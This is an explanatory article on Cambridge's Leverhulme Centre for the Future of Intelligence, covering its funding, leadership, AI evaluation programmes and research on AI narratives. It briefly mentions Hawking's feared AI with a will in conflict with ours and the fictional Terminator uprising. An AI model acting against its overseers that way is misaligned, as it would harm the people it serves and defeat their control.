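# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge: founding and programmes

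## How the centre was founded, funded and led, 2015 to 2026

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI, sometimes LCFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence. Its researchers come from philosophy, computer science, psychology, history, literature and design. Some use methods from psychology to test what machines can do. Others study the stories people tell about intelligent machines, or work on AI policy and ethics and teach master's courses in the subject. Cambridge announced the centre in December 2015 and opened it in October 2016, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that pays for academic research, funded the centre.

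### The grant

At the end of 2015 the Leverhulme Trust chose the four winners of its first Research Centres competition, each of which would receive up to £10 million over ten years (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, won one of the awards to develop a new research field on the long-term impacts of AI. The others went to Sue Black at Dundee for forensic science, Andrew Cooper at Liverpool for the design of new materials, and David Beerling at Sheffield for climate change mitigation. The call had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", as Trinity College, Cambridge, where Price is a Fellow, reported in *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The four centres could together draw up to £40 million over the decade, a large commitment for the Trust, whose awards for 2015 totalled about £110 million.

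The Leverhulme grant was a budget of up to £10 million over ten years rather than an endowment, and this shaped much of the centre's later history. A university invests an endowment and spends the return, which can support a centre for as long as the investments last. The Leverhulme money had a fixed term, after which the centre would need other funding. It averaged at most £1 million a year for a centre with researchers at four universities. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026), an advert for a full-time research post at CFI, gives a salary range on which ten people would cost between £377,000 and £460,000 a year, before pensions, overheads, events or staff to run the centre.

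The Trust has continued to offer fixed-term funding. In a later round, it offered up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, according to C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice to Cambridge researchers considering applying.

### A proposal from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The idea for CFI came from an older Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which investigates threats to humanity's future such as climate change, disease, war and new technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's Executive Director in 2015, helped develop the proposal there. The university's humanities research centre, CRASSH, also played a large part, and Price said that a bid across four universities could not have succeeded without it. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER credited both centres with the proposal but made clear that the new centre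 would stand alone.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) gave the fullest account of the founders' aims in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He wrote that the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI would be at the core of CFI. Its remit would be broader than that of CSER's work on AI, which concentrated on catastrophe and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. CFI would also study some near-term problems, such as weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and the philosophical and practical questions that follow if machines pass human intelligence later this century.

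Ó hÉigeartaigh's stated reason for broadening the scope was to set CSER's concerns about high-level AI in a wider context. The themes he listed were different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. The risk from a very intelligent machine is hard to assess without some account of what intelligence is and how it varies, and a centre that looked only at catastrophe would have had no obvious reason to study that. It would also have had little to do with technologies whose harms are serious but well short of existential.

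Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing for readers who already worried about AI risk, and in the same post he told them which institutes were hiring safety researchers. In its launch notice for a general audience, the University of Cambridge (2016) instead called CFI the first centre of its kind to examine both risks and benefits, in the short and long term. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's description, but the two would justify hiring rather different people.

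In the 2015 post, Ó hÉigeartaigh also promised about ten postdoctoral positions across Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley, Imperial and elsewhere, with researchers most likely to start in April 2017. An Executive Director would come first, in October 2016. He hoped to turn AI's long-term impact into a field in which the best people could expect lasting careers. Until then, the field had relied on much shorter-term funding. He described Elon Musk's separate $10 million grants programme of January 2015 as a huge boost. The Leverhulme award was larger, at about $15 million, and was guaranteed for a decade.

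Ten years is a long time for a grant, but it covers only part of a career. Someone who took one of those posts at thirty would be forty when the money ran out. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have seen this, since he added that the founders would "aim to build longer-lasting funding on top".

### Cambridge and its spokes

Price led the centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering who works on machine learning, as his deputy. The three other universities were "spokes", partners that hosted part of the research while Cambridge led. The AI researchers Murray Shanahan and Stuart Russell led the spokes at Imperial and Berkeley respectively.

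Oxford took part through Nick Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute, which the Oxford Martin School had set up in 2005 and which studied the prospect of machines smarter than people. The Oxford Martin School said in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that CFI would be based in Cambridge. Bostrom said the funding would let his institute expand its own research, so some of the £10 million was evidently meant for Oxford.

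Stephen Cave arrived as Executive Director ahead of schedule. The University of Cambridge announced his appointment on 4 July 2016 in *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016). *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'*, in The Long and Short, introduced him as a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. That made him an unusual choice for a post that Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected to be "very influential" in AI research. Price became Academic Director. Cave has stayed ever since, in a series of roles, and has been the main source of continuity in the centre's leadership.

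### Hawking's speech

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with a short, reasoned speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking.

In *LCFI Launch*, Hawking (2016) said that everything our civilisation has achieved, from fire to farming to understanding the cosmos, is a product of human intelligence. His argument relied mainly on the premise that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve. It follows, he said, that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence, and exceed it.

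If brains and computers can achieve the same things, it follows that computers can emulate human intelligence, but it is less clear that they can exceed it. Both might have about the same limit, and Hawking gave no reason to think that the human brain is well below it. *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the University of Cambridge's report on the evening, adds that a machine is free of the brain's limited memory and slow biochemical processing. With that addition, Hawking's conclusion looks sound. His premise concerns only what brains and computers can achieve, so a person could accept it and still doubt that a computer would be conscious.

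Hawking gave no date for any of this. He cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory at the board game Go and the enormous sums going into research as evidence that the field was advancing.

Stephen Hawking said that nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI had amplified their minds, but he had high hopes. Perhaps, he said, they could undo some of the damage that industrialisation had done to the natural world, and surely they would aim to end disease and poverty. These hopes rely on his opening claim that intelligence has produced everything of value so far. If that is true, having far more of it should make a large difference.

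Then he named four dangers:

- powerful autonomous weapons
- new ways for the few to oppress the many
- great disruption to the economy
- an AI that develops a will of its own, in conflict with ours

Of the dangers on Hawking's list, only that of a machine with a hostile will comes close to depending on the premise about brains and computers. Armies can field autonomous weapons, and governments can watch their citizens, using machines far less intelligent than humans. A listener who thought human-level AI impossible could therefore still accept most of the list, which may be part of why the speech suited a centre that planned to work on both near-term and long-term issues.

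Hawking concluded that powerful AI would be either the best event in human history or the worst, and that nobody could yet say which. He therefore saw a need for research, which he and a few others had called for in 2014, and considered CFI's work crucial to the future of the species. The "either... or" is the weakest step in his argument. Oppression and economic disruption come in degrees and could easily arrive alongside cures for diseases, so a mixed result is at least as natural a conclusion from his own list of benefits and dangers. The case for the centre still holds if the stakes are high, the outcome is open and people can learn to avoid some of the risks, and Hawking said or implied all of that.

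Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research from the University of Sussex who sat on CFI's advisory board, spoke the same evening. She said that AI has limitations, and that they become grave dangers when people use it uncritically. Her concern was that users would overestimate what machines can do, whereas Hawking worried mostly about machines that can do too much. CFI's later work on measuring the abilities of AI systems is as relevant to her concern as to his.

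Hawking's remark that there is "huge value in getting it right" appeared in the announcement of December 2015 and is not in his speech at the launch, more than ten months later. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a page that asks for donations, and the centre's own *About the project* both attribute it to the launch. The speech was similar but blunter, saying that AI "will be" the best or worst thing to happen to humanity, where the earlier quotation had "likely to be".

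### From seven projects to a set of programmes

The centre planned seven projects for a three-year first phase. The university named four of them at the launch: one on science, value and the future of intelligence, one on policy and responsible innovation, one on the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons, and one on trust and transparency. It also expected early work on what AI would mean for democracy.

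The number of projects grew, and Price counted ten in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated article for the European Philosophy of Science Association. Each had an academic leader, and most spanned more than one institution or had other outside partners. Some were technical, such as work on how to align AI reliably with human values or how to make a learning system's decisions understandable to people. Others belonged to the humanities and social sciences, including the project on the narratives people bring to AI. Most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, roughly the scale of hiring Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised.

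Price saw the projects both as research and as the "root structure" of a community, a way to reach good people in other fields and draw them into the subject. That helps explain why a centre with £1 million a year ran so many small projects instead of two or three big ones. CFI has since grouped its projects into programmes, which are longer-lasting lines of research with their own directors.

### Into the Institute for Technology and Humanity

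On 21 November 2023 the university brought CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems, together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes the three centres as under "one banner". CSER had deliberately launched CFI as a separate body eight years earlier. Within the institute, CFI kept its name, its directors and its own research. It also stayed in the School of Arts and Humanities, where the university placed ITH.

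Anna Korhonen, who directed the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, wanted the merger to bring together the people who develop AI and the people who investigate its implications, with humanities and social science scholars informing technical work that had mostly been done by engineers. Cave became the institute's first Director.

The same announcement gives a rare example of how a spoke works in practice. Dorian Peters, then an Associate Director of CFI, spent two days a week at Imperial, where she helped engineers build the centre's ideas about wellbeing and autonomy into their design work.

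The safest reading is that Oxford was a founding partner and that CFI no longer counts it as a spoke. CFI's current description of itself and the university's fundraising page list spokes only at Imperial and Berkeley. Neither gives a reason or a date for Oxford's absence. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 is an obvious possible reason, since the Oxford work was based at Bostrom's institute, but the Oxford Martin School was also a partner and still exists. Some other Cambridge documents still include Oxford. The University of Cambridge's *Research Software Engineer (Open Philanthropy)*, particulars for a job that closed to applicants in January 2025, gives the partners as Imperial and Berkeley near the beginning and as Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley further on. The Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that connects researchers with government, also lists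 Oxford in its entry for CFI. Probably someone copied an old paragraph.

### Who runs it now

Cave is now Academic Director, the title Price held at the launch, and a co-Director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). Rachel Adams is Executive Director. She founded and runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable approaches to governing AI. ITH announced her directorship and her appointment as a Research Professor together.

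Adams's position may be temporary. Before her appointment, the university advertised a *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, a post of three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026, open only to people already working at Cambridge. Nobody is named in the advert, but the titles match, and so does the arrangement, in which the Executive Director runs CFI while the Academic Director helps to run the Institute for Technology and Humanity. If Adams holds that post, her advertised term finishes at the end of December 2026. The institute's staff page for her, *Rachel Adams*, still listed her as Executive Director in May 2026.

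Another of the centre's senior people has taken a job in industry, and he may leave the centre. Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, an Associate Director of CFI who works on consciousness and the cognitive abilities of AI, for a new job titled "Philosopher" from May 2026, as the student newspaper Varsity reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the field would come to offer lasting careers. Shevlin appears to have one, though his new employer is a company.

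### After the ten years

Neither the Trust nor the university appears to have published an end date for the Leverhulme grant or announced a replacement. A ten-year term would end in December 2025 if counted from the award, or in October 2026 if counted from the opening. If the term began with the first research posts, which Ó hÉigeartaigh expected in April 2017, some months remain. In its accounts, the Leverhulme Trust (2024) still describes its Research Centres as funded over a decade, and it awarded three new ones in early 2025.

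CFI's job adverts offer slight evidence that the Leverhulme grant may have ended. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025) still described the centre as "Funded by the Leverhulme Trust". The February 2026 advert for the digital minds post has much the same paragraph about the centre but omits the Trust and the spokes. The change might reflect the end of the grant, but it might equally be the result of someone shortening the paragraph.

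CFI has for some time been raising money beyond its Leverhulme grant. The team that tests machine intelligence has had grants from the American funder Open Philanthropy, the consultancy Accenture, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and DARPA, the US military's research agency. These grants pay for specific projects. The Open Philanthropy project, for instance, was to build a set of university-level and professional tasks for AI agents, and the engineer's contract on it ran only to 30 September 2026. Project grants keep researchers employed, but they do little to fund what belongs to no single project, such as a director, visiting scholars or research that no funder has yet asked for, all of which the Leverhulme grant could cover.

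The university is evidently seeking more funding for the centre. It listed fundraising among the duties when it advertised for an Executive Director, and its donations page invites companies and philanthropists to support the centre. Meanwhile, CFI has kept hiring. The digital minds post, on a project led by Lucius Caviola about how people judge the moral status of AI systems, was for two years from May 2026, so it would end in 2028, after the original grant is likely to have ended.

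## Kinds of Intelligence: testing machines with methods from psychology

CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme measures what machines can do. Its premise is that intelligence takes several forms, so a single score does not show which abilities a system has or lacks. For example, two systems might each pass 60 out of 100 tests, with one failing nearly every test that needs memory and the other nearly every test that needs planning.

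Psychologists who compare the minds of different species have the same problem, and their subjects cannot read or answer questions. Over the last century they have developed tests that try to isolate one skill at a time. The programme borrows heavily from their field, comparative cognition.

Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, was the programme's first director, and the Cambridge psychologist Lucy Cheke succeeded her. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia who is also affiliated with CFI, has worked on all the projects described below. According to his CSER profile, his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) argues for evaluating natural and artificial intelligence together.

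### An arena for animal tests

The programme's first large project was a simulated animal laboratory, which Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Animal-AI Environment*. All six authors, three of whom worked at CFI's Imperial spoke, gave CFI as an affiliation. They objected to the way researchers tested game-playing AI, because a program could reach superhuman scores on the game it had trained on, or a slight variation, without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

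Beyret and colleagues illustrated the problem with mazes. They trained one agent on randomised two-by-two mazes and another in arenas with scattered walls. The first solved 99% of two-by-two mazes, but only 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones. The second scored 64%, 70%, 53% and 39% on the same designs. They stressed that the second agent's score fell less as the mazes became less familiar, but the first agent still did better on all four designs. The experiment is good evidence that scores on familiar mazes overstate an agent's skill at navigation, though it gives only weak support for varied training as the cure.

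A second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), describes a later version of the laboratory. The arena is a fenced square, 40 units by 40, and the agent is one unit across. The agent sees the arena from its own position, as an animal would. At each step it can move forwards, move backwards or do neither, and turn six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. The researcher adds walls, ramps, tunnels, blocks that the agent can push, food, and things to avoid. Touching a green sphere, which is food, earns a reward and ends the test. Touching a red zone takes 1 off the agent's reward and also ends the test.

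The agent's reward starts at zero and falls by 1/t at every step, where t is the maximum number of steps. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the agent reaches food worth 1 at step 100. It has lost 100/250 = 0.4 by then, so it scores 0.6. If it never finds the food, it ends with −1. The steady loss imitates the hunger of laboratory animals, which often have food withheld before an experiment so that they will look for it quickly.

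The researcher also sets a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0, the agent in this example passes if it finds the food before time runs out, while with a pass mark of 0.5, it has to find the food by step 125. The higher mark tests speed as well as the ability to find food, so the share of tests an agent passes depends partly on the mark the researcher chose.

Some tests concern object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In one, the program holds the agent still while food drops behind a wall, then releases it. An agent that keeps track of the food will go round the wall, while one that responds only to what it can see has nothing to aim for. In another, the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall on the left. Psychologists have run similar tests on infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot.

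A single success proves little, because an agent that always turned left would pass the second test. Researchers therefore need many variations, and the project's library has over 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone. They can also change details that should not matter, such as the colour of a wall, and see whether the agent still succeeds.

### The competition and the children

The main set of tests, the Animal-AI Testbed, has 300 tasks in three variants each, or 900 in all. They fall into ten levels, which run from fetching food in an open arena, through choosing between rewards and remembering a room in the dark, to using blocks as tools. In 2019 the team used the testbed for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, and kept the tests secret so that nobody could train on them. At the halfway point the best entries scored about 40%. Beyret and colleagues put human performance close to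 100%.

The winner, an agent called Trrrrr, used a customised version of PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. Voudouris and colleagues compared it and the runner-up with 59 children aged six to ten, who each played four tasks from every level. The children did significantly better overall, although both agents beat them at fetching food in the open and roughly matched them at choosing between rewards. The levels on object permanence, comparing quantities and causal reasoning were difficult for the children too. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of nearly 100% for humans, unless that figure came from adults.

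Voudouris and colleagues also trained two agents, Dreamer-v3 and plain PPO, on a third of the testbed, an advantage that no competitor had. Dreamer-v3, then a leading system, would have come 25th out of 64, and plain PPO 61st. An agent that followed a few hand-written rules would have come 27th, and one that acted at random 60th. The winner also ran on PPO, so its customisation and training must explain most of its lead over plain PPO. Beyret and colleagues had warned that a result in the arena measures an algorithm and its training together, so it cannot show which algorithm is better.

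The competitors were small agents that had learned only in the arena, and their scores are no guide to what AI can do in 2026. In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf of CFI and others used the arena to test language models that accept images as well as text, though AI has since advanced well beyond those models too.

Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), in *Articulated Animal AI*, raised two objections to the arena and built an alternative. The first was that researchers had to position objects by hand, which encourages agents to learn particular layouts. This seems mostly wrong, since the 2019 version already let researchers randomise positions, sizes and colours. The second objection, that a sphere without limbs is a poor stand-in for an animal, is stronger. Beyret and colleagues chose a simple body on purpose, so that an agent would not fail a memory test through clumsiness. As a result, the arena cannot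 test anything that depends on grasping or on control of a body.

### Rating tasks on general scales

Language models have the opposite problem, because researchers have written hundreds of benchmarks for them. Many are named after an ability such as "reasoning", but models that do well on one often do badly on another with the same label. The programme's second large project tries to put all such tests on common scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. A revised version with the same title and headline figures appeared in Nature on 1 April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

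Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes the work as led by Cambridge, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers in collaboration with Princeton and Valencia. Seven of the 25 authors listed on the 2025 version, including Zhou, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, gave CFI as an affiliation.

The method begins with 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand a task can make, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

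Zhou and colleagues intended a level to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. Their formal definition sets an item's level at the highest l for which a group of 10^l people would almost always include someone who gets the item right. "Highest" must be a slip for "lowest", since a larger group is always at least as likely to include such a person. The researchers left the proper calibration of levels to later work.

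The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 16,108 items on 18 scales. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Next they ran 15 language models on the items. To find a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its success rate at each level of demand, using only items on which no other demand was higher, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

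An ability is more stable than an ordinary score. On the items that mainly test natural science, Meta's largest Llama model scored 62%, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the score to below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

A short example in the 2025 version by Zhou and colleagues shows how to use a profile. A system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system is predicted to fail because its second ability is at 2 and the task demands 4. It has more than enough of the other three abilities, so improving them would not help. Raising the second to 4 would give the system about an even chance of success, since an ability's level is the demand at which the system succeeds 50% of the time.

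In the Nature version, the team replaced this example with a real model, a small version of the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. The corresponding demands of a typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, are 2, 1 and 0, and the model got 90.5% right. On the hard part of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3%. The model did worse on the harder questions, as its profile suggests, but a reader with only the profile might have guessed a score nearer 50%. Several demands near a model's limit are probably harder to meet together than one at a time, so comparing profiles by eye gives only a rough forecast.

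### How well the ratings predict success

To make more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and its only inputs are an item's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared these predictors with a Llama model they had trained on the full text of the questions, and with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words.

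Their main measure, AUROC, compares a randomly chosen item that the model got right with a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. It is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages below, from the 2025 version, give more weight to the stronger models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
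|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks the ratings do no better than the trained Llama model, but they need far less computing time, taking four seconds on a laptop processor compared with about 300 hours on a specialised chip. They do better than the Llama model on unfamiliar material, where forecasts are most useful. Even there, the predictor puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. This is accurate enough to help someone choose between models, but not nearly enough to certify that a model will get a particular medical question right.

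The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues asked whether each of the 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demand on the abilities it was supposed to test and made only low demands on everything else. None did both. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but the demand that varied widely across its questions was for attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a patient's notes. A company that chose a model by its "reasoning" score could easily be selecting for a different ability. This strongly supports the programme's premise, and Margaret Boden's worry at the centre's launch that people would use AI without understanding its limits.

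### Where the method is open to doubt

The most obvious worry is that a language model assigns the ratings. The team replies that people agree with it. Five people rated samples of items for every scale and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, scored 0.83. But all five people co-wrote the paper, so this shows only that people who know the rubrics well read them much as GPT-4o does, and outsiders might not. The forecasts are better evidence that the ratings track something real, because otherwise the ratings would not help predict success on benchmarks that the predictor had never seen.

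The study also used GPT-4o to screen the items for quality and help grade the answers, and it was one of the 15 models tested. Its performance was the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. This may be because the team dropped items when two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, which would have left it with cleaner results than the other models. GPT-4o's own ratings are probably not the reason, since the two predictors that did not use them also did best on GPT-4o.

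The team also chose the list of abilities in advance. The usual alternative is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain why systems that do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. In the *ADELE technical blog*, the team argues that factor analysis tends to find only one to three abilities, which is hard to reconcile with how uneven language models' abilities are. The results also depend on which models a researcher includes, and two such studies, a few months apart, found different factors. Zhou and colleagues instead treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other. They add that their reasoning scales might have looked useless before 2025, when few models reasoned at length, but have since become informative.

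This is a good argument for choosing some list in advance, but it does not show that these 18 are the right ones. The two versions of the paper also seem inconsistent about how many are necessary. In 2025 the team reported that six dimensions could predict about as well as the full set, but in Nature they wrote that no subset came close in predictive or explanatory power. If the earlier finding holds, the successful forecasts do little to justify the other scales, which would have to be justified by how they help people understand failures.

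The most serious doubt concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with many steps. The 16,108 items are text questions with answers that a program can check, and the team excluded tasks that call for lengthy answers. Zhou and colleagues accept that their scales leave out navigation, images and robotics, and that grading agents may take more advanced methods. They say other researchers can add scales and items without disturbing the existing ones. That would work for missing abilities, but it is less clear that it would work for an agent that makes a mistake at step 20 and has to notice it at step 50. One scale rises with the time a person would need for a task, but none specifically measures recovery from errors over a long job. CFI's Open Philanthropy project on tasks for agents could provide some of the missing evidence.

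Stronger models are also harder to predict. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only to 0.826. The team attributes this partly to a shortage of very hard items and plans to extend the scales beyond 5. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than o1, so the scales would need that extension before the method could reveal much about these models' limits.

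### Measuring propensities

A system can also fail because of how it tends to behave. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extended the method to such tendencies, which they call propensities. Four of the 14 authors belong to CFI (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Ben Slater, Jonathan Prunty and Hernández-Orallo), and the lead author is at Valencia. OpenAI, whose models are among those that Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues test, supports his research through a grant to a programme at CFI.

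In their model, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that is not risk-averse enough gambles on the $500. Each task therefore has an "ideal band" of risk aversion. The chance of success is highest in the middle of the band, drops to about half at either edge and approaches zero far outside it.

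Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to make claims about things one does not know. They instructed 12 language models to lean one way or the other, to varying degrees, and checked whether the measured propensity matched the instructed one. For most models and propensities, the two had a correlation of 0.9 or more. The exceptions included Nemotron, an Nvidia model that hardly changed when told to be introverted or extraverted.

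They then tested whether propensities improve forecasts on six existing benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind. When the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by a negligible 0.0015. On benchmarks new to the predictor, the gain was 0.019, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and exam questions give a system little opportunity to show propensities such as recklessness or shyness. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when AI agents work for long periods or deal with other people, but leave this for future work.

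## AI Narratives and Global AI Narratives: how stories shape expectations of AI

A group at CFI studies what people expect of intelligent machines by looking at AI narratives, meaning portrayals of such machines in novels, films, news reports and adverts. Its central claim is that these portrayals influence what researchers build, what the public hopes for or fears, and what governments regulate.

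The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, described how this might happen in its November 2018 report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. Stories that promise too much can feed hype, and the public may lose confidence when the technology disappoints. Frightening stories can lead to needless regulation or put people off a useful technology. Either kind can draw attention away from duller problems, such as biased software. The report draws a lesson from nuclear power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, a senior American official, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing the promise as an example of hype decades later. Some of the experts consulted thought fear of nuclear power had done some good by helping to make engineers careful about safety.

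The report came out of the AI Narratives project, which CFI and the Royal Society ran together in 2017 and 2018. The Society became interested while asking the public about machine learning, and it supplied three of the project's seven team members. The other four were Stephen Cave, who then ran CFI; Kanta Dihal, who coordinated the research; Sarah Dillon, who directed CFI's programme on narratives and justice; and Beth Singler, a research fellow at Homerton College, Cambridge. The project's four workshops drew more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians.

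The Leverhulme grant funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Singler through a Cambridge institute for science and religion. Dihal later received additional money from Templeton and from DeepMind's ethics unit, so an AI company helped fund research on how people see AI.

### Four hopes, four fears

Stories about intelligent machines are nearly three thousand years old. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, begin with the Iliad, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help in his forge. They think stories from the Iliad to Hollywood share the same tension. People want servants, soldiers and lovers that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", but a machine that capable might have a mind of its own.

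Cave and Dihal turned this into a scheme in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), based on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. It has four hopes, each paired with a fear:

- Immortality, the hope of a much longer life, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist's mind survives on a computer and becomes a dictator, and his wife dies shutting it down.
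- Ease, a life free of work, goes with obsolescence. The humans of *WALL-E* (2008) have machines to do everything for them, and nothing left to do.
- Gratification, having one's desires met, goes with alienation, in which people no longer need each other. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), Nathanael falls in love with the beautiful Olimpia, finds out that she is an automaton, and kills himself.
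- Dominance, or power over others, goes with uprising. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network becomes self-aware and turns on the humans it was meant to defend.

Cave and Dihal argue that whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true depends on control. The argument fits *Terminator* well but obsolescence less well, because a worker can lose a job to a machine that does exactly what its owner wants. In such cases it matters who has control, and most people doubt that they do.

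### What the British public thought

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about the eight scenarios. Kate Coughlan worked at the BBC, whose market research panel supplied 1,078 respondents, weighted to match the UK population. Those who had heard of AI, 85% of the total, first described it in their own words. They then read a short definition and one sentence on each scenario, in random order and with no indication that the scenarios came in pairs. For gratification, they read that AI might become "the perfect friend", always there to listen and ready to meet every desire.

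People said which scenarios they had heard of, then rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They also rated how likely each was to come true, again from 1 to 10. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
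| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only the narratives about ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The idea of AI as a perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that people recognise the fears that accompany a hope for AI, even when it is described in positive terms.

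Cave and colleagues also took the survey as some evidence for the pairs, since people were about as likely to have heard of a hope as of its matching fear. This evidence is weak, because uprising and dominance, which are a pair, are 14 points apart, while alienation and immortality, which belong to different pairs, differ by one. A better test would be whether people who worried about one half of a pair also worried about the other, but the paper gives only totals. The survey's sentence on obsolescence also mentioned relationships and socialising, which belong under alienation, and the researchers admit that this may have blurred the answers to both.

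Of the 622 people who described AI, 42% gave a plausible answer about computers doing things that take thought, and 25% mentioned robots. Some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### Beyond the English-speaking world

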